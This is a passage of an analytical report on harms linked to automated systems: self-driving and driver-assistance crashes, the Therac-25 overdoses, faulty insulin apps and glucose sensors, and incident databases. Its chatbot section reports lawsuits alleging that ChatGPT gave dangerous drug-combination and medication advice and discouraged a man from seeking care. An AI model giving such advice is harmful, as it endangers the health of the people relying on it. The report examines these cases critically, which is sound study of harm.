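Uber had technical or commercial reasons for each of these choices, but all of them relied on the operator watching the road. Its layers of defense therefore shared a weakness, or a "hole" in Reason's Swiss cheese model. An attentive operator could compensate for poor prediction, delayed braking and the disabled Volvo emergency braking system. This operator was looking at her phone, and the software did not alert her until it was too late.

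Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it considered that a pedestrian might be jaywalking. Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed active, two people rode in each car, and a new camera system alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation shows that Uber had repaired this fault, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrian behaviour.

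### Crossing trucks

Tesla's Autopilot also needs a human supervisor, but that person is a customer without the three weeks of training that Uber gave its operators. Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 when his Model S drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning across the highway. NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic and that Brown had relied on the system too much. Jeremy Banner died in a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, about ten seconds after turning Autopilot on. Another fatal crash occurred in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer at highway speed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that an attentive driver would have seen that truck in time to avoid it.

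These crashes were strikingly similar, whereas Perrow expected accidents in complex systems to repeat only rarely. Leveson's account fits them better because Autopilot was safe only if the software or the driver watched for crossing traffic, and neither did so reliably.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, and closed it in April 2024. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use at the time or shortly before. They studied video, event recorders and data logs in depth for the 446 earlier crashes. The other 510 were reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. For these, the staff relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some.

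| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have cancelled automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The driver was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
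| Excluded: unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot was not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: evidence was inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

Investigators excluded more than half of the 29 fatal crashes after examining them closely, so 29 is not a count of deaths caused by Autopilot. Four cases were inconclusive, and Autopilot's involvement in them cannot be ruled out.

The 13 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 frontal crashes of all severities, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 and at least ten in 19. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA concluded that the warnings did not keep drivers engaged.

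NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and found that Tesla combined unusually weak driver monitoring with few restrictions on use. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched automatic steering off, whereas the other systems tested paused and resumed by themselves. This design may discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. It also helps to explain the 111 crashes after an apparently accidental override, in which speed control stayed on but nothing kept the car in its lane.

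Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot in December 2023 and changed the software's controls and warnings. In its recall filing, as quoted by NHTSA, Tesla accepted that the earlier controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA opened a new inquiry in 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. One part of the remedy, a simpler way to turn Autopilot on, was not the default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

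The investigation provides good evidence that many of these crashes were avoidable, but much weaker evidence that Autopilot makes crashes more common, because people who drive unaided also fail to look at the road. NHTSA explained that it could not calculate a reliable crash rate from Tesla's data. Tesla mainly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record, and some crashes with Autopilot engaged never reached Tesla's system. NHTSA could still find a defect without knowing Autopilot's net effect on crashes, because a pattern of avoidable crashes followed from how the product dealt with inattentive drivers.

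### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also obeys traffic signals and can drive on city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot. Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to the name.

NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. Teslas now rely on cameras without radar, and sun glare or fog can block the cameras' view. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that often comes before a recall, to assess whether drivers get enough time to respond (NHTSA (2026)). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* counts nine incidents possibly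 linked to the problem, one of them fatal, with six more under review. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that a Tesla update might have prevented only three of the nine. In July the agency was still asking Tesla for data (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD breaking traffic laws. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) traces it to 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Red lights are an ordinary part of driving, so these reports are harder to attribute to rare conditions than crashes in poor visibility, a recognised difficulty for cameras. The reports do not establish how often such violations occur, because they include no measure of exposure, such as miles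 driven.

### The house in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. Over the next four weeks, the public explanation of the crash changed almost completely.

The driver, Michael Butler, told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. Three days after the crash, ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as "using an automated driving feature" but said the feature's role was unclear. Tesla disputed Butler's account. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that Butler had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the pedal was still down after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash* (2026).

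Butler told police that he had been delivering food, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), citing the arrest affidavit, adds that he denied having felt ill, that police found no alcohol or common street drugs in his system, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that nobody had touched the brake in the final minute.

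*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the preliminary report the NTSB released on 15 July, confirms that Butler had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where he had to turn right, but the car went straight on.

Some news reports then went beyond the evidence. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* states that the finding "clears" the software and that NTSB blames the driver. The text of Condon's (2026) *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* is more careful, saying only that the finding suggests the software was not to blame, but the headline says a human was steering the car. NTSB had mentioned the accelerator but not the steering, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

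The override is strong evidence that FSD did not set the car's speed of 70 mph on a residential street, but it does not explain why Butler pressed the pedal. He may have pressed it deliberately, and The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". He may also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, in which case his account and Tesla's data could both be true. It is also unclear what the software was still controlling after the override, what warnings it gave, and whether a better design would have withheld full power on such a street. Butler faces a manslaughter charge, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

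### With and without a supervisor

The handover from system to driver is often the dangerous moment in supervised driving. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, with driver assistance on, when it reached a section closed for roadworks. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning, and caught fire. Three university students died.

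The system had detected the obstacle and the driver had responded quickly, so neither failed in the way that Uber's software and operator did, but too little time was left to avoid the crash. At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second, and a driver who has not been steering must work out what is wrong before choosing what to do. The driver had also received earlier warnings about inattention and about keeping hands on the wheel. The following month, China's industry ministry told manufacturers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do, which may reduce misplaced trust but does not give drivers more time to respond to an obstacle.

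Unsupervised systems don't hand control to a human driver, so their software must also deal with what happens after something goes wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

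The software was designed to pull over after a side collision, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken this impact for a side collision. With a person under the car, the safest response was for the car to stay still, and a human driver who had just hit someone would very probably have done that. The initial collision may have been largely unavoidable, since another driver caused it. The dragging was an additional harm, caused by a safety routine that acted on false information, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

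The two kinds of system therefore tend to fail differently. A supervised car can crash because the software and the human each leave a task to the other. An unsupervised car avoids the problem of a bored supervisor, but nobody on board can notice that the software has misinterpreted the situation. Waymo's driverless taxis have been involved in fatal crashes, though these matter mainly for estimates of deaths per mile. The Uber car in Tempe had some of the weaknesses of both kinds. Uber intended its software to drive alone eventually, but at the time it still needed a supervisor, and it drove well enough that she stopped watching.

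Tesla is now moving from cars that a driver must supervise to cars without a driver. It began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how the company had certified a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). Without pedals, nobody in a Cybercab can press the accelerator to the floor, as Butler did, or brake if the software misses a red light.

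### Driver or system

Investigators can agree on the facts of a crash and still attribute it differently because they are answering different questions. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system while distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Indonesia's investigators had declined to rank the nine factors in the Lion Air crash, but the NTSB's format puts one cause first, so people who read only that sentence will probably blame the operator.

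The rest of the investigation makes that reading hard to defend. NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The more reliable the system is, the less likely they are to catch a failure. If that is right, replacing her with another lone operator would have done little to prevent another death, and changing the software, the staffing or the monitoring would have done more. She still broke a clear rule, and a court could reasonably hold her responsible for that. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

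NHTSA looks first at the product, so in its view a driver's inattention does not clear the manufacturer, which should have expected it and designed for it. When the agency closed the Autopilot case, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and attributed avoidable crashes to the "foreseeable misuse" that followed. Tesla usually replies that it tells drivers to stay fully attentive, which is a fair point about an individual driver's duties but a poor basis for predicting what several million drivers will do.

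Civil courts can divide responsibility by percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver responsible for the rest. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which, as Tesla pointed out, overrode part of Autopilot. The case is not a precedent for Katy, where the facts are different and still incomplete, but it shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible despite evidence of an override. The percentages express a judgement about duty and fault rather than how much each party raised the probability of the crash, so they don't justify counting a third of a death against Autopilot.

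All of these methods need data from the vehicle, which outsiders often cannot see. A Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had reported its driver assistance as engaged, but that the details in the public record were redacted. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found three more fatal crashes in the federal filings, again with redactions. Knowing that the system was engaged is not enough to establish why a crash happened. It was engaged in the Warrenton crash too, but the driver had time to avoid the truck. After the Katy crash, the public first heard that the system was engaged, before investigators recovered the accelerator data.

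## Case reports of harm from medical software and devices

Medical software is used mostly on people who are already ill, so a death it contributes to can appear to be caused by the disease. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a well-documented exception because the injuries it caused were so extreme. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. No official body ever investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, and information about how the manufacturer developed the software is only partial.

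### How the Therac-25 overdosed patients

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over an area wide enough to be safe. In X-ray mode, the beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that this mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the patient could receive a concentrated and possibly lethal dose.

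In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, while the software was setting the magnets that bend the beam. The software should have checked for edits the whole time, but it stopped checking after the first of several short delays and missed her correction. A separate routine running at the same time detected the correction and positioned the turntable for electrons. The screen now showed an electron treatment and the turntable was set for one, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, and no part of the software checked that the beam settings matched the turntable position.

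The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading that showed only 6 of 202 units delivered. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so a huge dose registered as a tiny one. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, her usual response to a pause, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, an older unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

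A different error led to the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Before a treatment, the operator could rotate the turntable to a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed where the beam would fall. While the machine was getting ready, a test routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The software checked that the turntable had left the mirror position only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was one byte long and could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the full beam came on with the mirror in its path. AECL fixed the error by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding to it.

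The first of these errors also existed in an older machine, the Therac-20, where it injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen, which triggered the same bug. The machine's independent circuits then stopped the beam from turning on.

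AECL had left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 because the computer could do the same job. The same program therefore controlled the beam and checked it, so one bug could defeat both functions. AECL did not include programming errors in its 1983 safety analysis, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
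|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but much lower than in the later Yakima case | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of complications of the overdose after five months |
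| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications of the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

A normal single treatment was about 200 rads. The overdoses therefore killed three people, one of whom was already dying. The two known bugs explain the Tyler cases and the second Yakima case. Nobody can say which fault lay behind the first three, though an FDA official thought that the Hamilton overdose had probably happened in the same way as the last one. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.)

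### Why nobody believed the early reports

The patient in Marietta told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread beam, its engineers said it could not. At the time, US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and the FDA apparently did not hear of the case until after the Tyler accidents.

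In Hamilton, the operator tried the treatment five times because the display kept reading "no dose". AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected a faulty switch. It redesigned the switch logic and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant and the Canadian regulator asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one until after the last accident.

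That claimed improvement led staff in the next case, at Yakima, to look for other causes of a striped burn on a patient's hip. They even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist, quoted by Leveson and Turner, later wrote that after such an improvement they did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why it could not have, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. After the first Tyler accident, AECL staff again said they knew of no other overdoses, and its engineers suggested an electric shock as the cause. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, four days before the second Tyler patient received his overdose.

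The company treated the lack of confirmed cases as evidence against each new report, so no report could become the first confirmed case. Operators had also learned to ignore warnings. At one clinic, the machine reported as many as 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the manuals did not explain the malfunction codes.

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator to repeat her steps until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which took practice because they had to type fast enough. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. In February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, the US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The eventual repair included hardware that could shut off the beam without the software. AECL's quality manager acknowledged that changes planned after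 the Tyler overdoses, but not yet installed, would have prevented the last overdose.

Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing bugs one at a time did not make the Therac-25 safe, because there would always be another bug. The Therac-20 is good evidence for this view, because it protected its users from a bug that nobody had yet found.

### Insulin pumps and glucose sensors

In an automated insulin system, a sensor on the body estimates glucose, software adjusts the dose, a pump delivers it, and often a phone app displays the results. In February 2024, the pump manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of its iPhone app. The app sometimes crashed, and the phone's operating system automatically restarted it. When this cycle repeated, the extra Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut off early and stop delivering insulin. Without insulin, a person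 can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

The crash was an ordinary software fault that became dangerous through the interaction between the app, the phone and the pump. Restarting a crashed app is sensible behaviour for a phone, and testing the pump alone would have revealed nothing wrong. Tandem issued a corrected version in March, warned in August that batteries might still be draining, and released another version that month.

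The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 affected apps in the United States and 224 reported injuries by mid-April 2024, with no deaths. A later company update, which 24x7 Magazine summarised, gives 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospital admissions. The second count may be lower because Tandem rejected some of the earlier reports or counted only more serious ones.

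In November 2025, Abbott began recalling some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that showed glucose levels lower than the true ones. A person who trusts such a reading may eat carbohydrates or skip insulin, either of which raises glucose. A pump that sets doses from the same sensor would also give too little insulin, without anyone making a decision. The FDA's notice describes people's mistaken decisions and gives no figure for pumps, so it is unclear how much of the harm involved automated pumps.

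Such a pump relies on a single sensor, as MCAS did. A person with diabetes can check the sensor with a finger-prick blood test, which the FDA advises when a reading does not match symptoms. But Abbott sells these sensors largely to replace that test, so many users would have had no routine second measurement.

Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths by 14 November 2025, according to Fox Business' *7 deaths linked to faulty blood glucose monitors*. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue" as of 7 January 2026. The issue affected about 3 million sensors. HealthDay reports that about 60 of the first 700 or so injuries, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States.

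"Associated with" is weaker than "caused by" and means that somebody reported the death and connected it to the problem. Such a death might be that of a person who skipped insulin because of a false reading and died of ketoacidosis, or of a person who died of a heart attack while wearing a sensor from a faulty batch. The FDA has not published enough detail to tell how many of the seven deaths were of each kind. Seven could also be too low, because a family or doctor who never suspected the sensor would not have reported the death.

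### A sinus-surgery device before and after AI

In 2021 Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient's head during sinus operations. According to Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025.

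Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing. One of them alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in ..." when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

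Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Surgeons may also have used TruDi far more often after 2021, but there are no public figures for the number of operations. If use grew about ninefold, the number of reports per operation did not change. Hospitals may have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one event. Acclarent may also have made other changes in the same update.

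Even if the device did become less safe, the learned component may not be responsible. Acclarent said this component recognises anatomy and plans a path between two points, whereas most of the alleged injuries involved the position of instruments. An error in the component could have affected instrument position, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. The two stroke cases are weak evidence because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, which makes it harder to separate the device's effect from that of other features of the surgery.

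As Integra says, a report shows only that the device was present, but that does not explain why there are so many more reports. The number of operations with each software version and the recorded instrument positions would help considerably to explain the increase. Trials before sale might also have helped. Most AI devices reach the US market without tests on patients, because manufacturers may cite an earlier device that had no AI. The FDA let AECL sell the Therac-25 by a similar route, which requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Yet AECL had removed safety circuits that the Therac-25's predecessor relied on.

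### Advice from chatbots

The public record of harm from chatbots consists of a few medical reports and a growing number of lawsuits. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one of the better-documented poisonings, which was not fatal. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*).

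Bromide poisoning was common in the early twentieth century, and doctors could identify it. However, BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify the man's exchange with ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the chatbot recommended eating bromide or only named it as a chemical substitute for chloride.

The death of Sam Nelson, who had combined alcohol with Xanax and kratom, raises the opposite difficulty. His parents' lawsuit makes detailed claims about what the chatbot told him. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* reports that he died of asphyxiation, and that ChatGPT told him kratom and Xanax were safe together and suggested doses. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*, OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that the model is no longer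 available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Even if the transcripts support his parents, a court would have to consider what he would have taken without the advice and how much the alcohol contributed.

It is harder to determine medically whether ChatGPT contributed to the death of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports the coaching as fact, but it is an allegation by Wan's family. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy also occurs in people who take their medication, although poorly controlled seizures make it more likely. If ChatGPT did design her schedule for stopping the drug, it probably raised her risk, but nobody can be sure that she would otherwise have lived.

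Advice can also do harm by delaying treatment. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Had he died, his doctors would have recorded a clot as the cause, and only someone who read his messages would have known that the chatbot might have contributed.

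These cases are few compared with the number of users. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. It also cites tests in which chatbots gave unsafe answers, such as recommending water for infants. The tests do not show how many people follow such advice, and nobody has counted the people who saw a doctor in time because a chatbot told them to. Chatbots have plausibly contributed to some accidental deaths, but the public cases cannot show how many, or whether chatbots do more harm than good.

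### Why causes are harder to establish in medicine

Unlike most airline passengers, patients may already be seriously ill, so the main question after a death is often whether they would have died soon anyway. The woman in Hamilton died of her cancer three months after her overdose. The man in Yakima had terminal cancer, and his family argued that the overdose had made him die sooner and suffer more. In such cases, investigators have to estimate how much life the patient lost, which is much harder than establishing that the machine malfunctioned.

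Clinicians also affect the outcome. They catch many software errors, which then leave little evidence, but they sometimes add to the harm or discard evidence. Doctors in Marietta at first attributed the burn to the patient's disease or a normal reaction, and sent her back for more treatment on the same machine. By the time staff at Yakima recognised the first striped burn as abnormal, they had thrown away the slotted trays that might have explained it. A surgical navigation error can injure a patient only if the surgeon relies on it, so the same injury can have both a software cause and a human one. Trials of clinicians working with AI can separate these effects on average, but not for a particular patient.

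Investigators seldom have anything like a flight recorder. The Therac-25 kept no adequate record of what it did, and AECL told users that the computer lacked the memory for one. The hospital in Marietta had also switched off the printout of treatment data. Newer devices store far more, but the manufacturer often controls the data. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. The company declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other reports were mistaken.

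No independent board investigates every death that may involve medical software. The FDA can order a company to correct a defective device, but it relies heavily on companies and hospitals to report problems. In 1989 the head of the US Congress's audit office cited a study suggesting that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals (Leveson and Turner also mention this study). Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals the following year. Researchers who study MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, are still limited to the problems that people chose to report.

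Investigators could establish the cause at Tyler because few other things burn a patient that way, and because Hager could reproduce the fault. Case reports probably over-represent such harms, since failures that resemble ordinary illness are less likely to arouse suspicion. At a 1986 meeting, Therac-25 users also discussed problems that made the machine deliver 10 to 30 per cent too little radiation. A patient whose tumour grew back after such a treatment would have died of cancer, and probably no one would have examined the machine.

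## Incident databases that count harm without measuring use

A death can enter an incident database only if somebody suspects the software and reports the death. The larger databases hold thousands of such reports, which can reveal patterns that no single investigation would show. But the databases seldom record how much each system was used, so readers cannot calculate rates of harm from their counts alone.

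### How reports reach the databases

The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories, so a death that no journalist covered has little chance of appearing there. Members of the public submit stories, editors decide which to accept, and several stories about one event count as a single incident. The database held about 1,000 incidents when Tuovinen searched it in April 2025.

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must by law report certain events to the FDA's MAUDE database, while doctors, patients and consumers may report voluntarily. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* gives a total of several hundred thousand reports a year. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for problems with all the products it regulates and scheduled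 it to replace MAUDE in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note, predicts that the new system will make reports easier to search but says companies' duty to report is unchanged.

The Standing General Order applies to 106 companies named by NHTSA, according to the agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A company must report a crash on a public road if its automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or struck or injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes that led to a tow and many that caused only property damage. A lawsuit or news story triggers the duty to report, even if the company has not verified the claim.

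### Fatal incidents in public databases

To see how AI systems had been linked to deaths, Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection that also accepts incidents that don't involve AI. The search terms included "death", "fatal", "kill" and "suicide". Tuovinen added incidents that the OECD's automated news monitor had labelled as involving death, then sorted the results into five categories.

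| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Robots | Over 50 incidents, among them well over 30 fatal crashes of cars with some automation and about 15 incidents with robotic weapons or other military systems |
| Essential services | A staffing algorithm in homes for the elderly; a system that ranked patients for liver transplants |
| Hazardous guidance | People killed while following directions from a navigation app |
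| Algorithmic recommendations | Deaths by accident or suicide after social media platforms had promoted harmful content |
| Conversational agents | Two suicides in which people suspected that a chatbot had played a part |

These are not counts of accidental deaths, because suicides and military killings are intentional and some of the incidents were only potentially fatal. Tuovinen also warns that many of the robots had no AI. Surgeons control surgical robots remotely, and industrial robots usually follow conventional programs. Those industrial robots could still count as deployed AI systems in the broad sense used here, but robots that a surgeon steers throughout could not.

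The car crashes are the most relevant group. Most involved Teslas, and it was often unclear whether Autopilot was on. NHTSA excluded more than half of the fatal crashes in its Autopilot investigation, so a list compiled from news stories probably includes many crashes that Autopilot did not cause. Tuovinen did all the sorting alone, and a second person might have drawn the categories differently. Car crashes may also dominate partly because journalists are more likely to report them than, for example, a patient's death after a wrong reading from a glucose sensor.

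### Why a falling share need not mean fewer failures

MIT publishes a tracker in which a language model classifies every incident in the AI Incident Database. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. The first share could therefore have fallen without AI systems becoming more reliable. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents.

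A category's share falls whenever the other categories grow faster, even if the category is growing too. Suppose a database gains 100 incidents in one year, 60 of them reliability failures, and 400 incidents four years later, 120 of them reliability failures. The share of reliability failures has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent, while their number has doubled. If people use AI ten times as much by then, reported failures per use have fallen by four-fifths. The database gives the share and the count, but without data on use, readers cannot tell whether the systems became safer to use.

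Editors and journalists may also have lost interest in ordinary malfunctions as convincing fake videos appeared. MIT says its classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that readers should treat the trends as indicative. The trend covers harms of every kind, so it is weak evidence about deaths.

### Crashes under the Standing General Order

NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 driver assistance, even though driver assistance is installed in millions of cars and automated driving systems in far fewer.

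Part of the explanation is the reporting threshold. Nearly half of the expected reports on automated driving concern minor crashes, which companies don't have to report for driver assistance. Another part is how much companies know about crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that automated driving systems usually record detailed data and transmit it quickly. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts the company, and the owner may not mention that the feature was on. A manufacturer that collects more data can therefore look more dangerous than a competitor whose cars crash just as often.

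One crash can appear in several reports, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash with different information. NHTSA assigns these reports a shared number, but an incorrect or missing vehicle number can prevent a match. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without those fields, an outsider can hardly tell whether a death involved an edge case or a fault that the next software version corrected.

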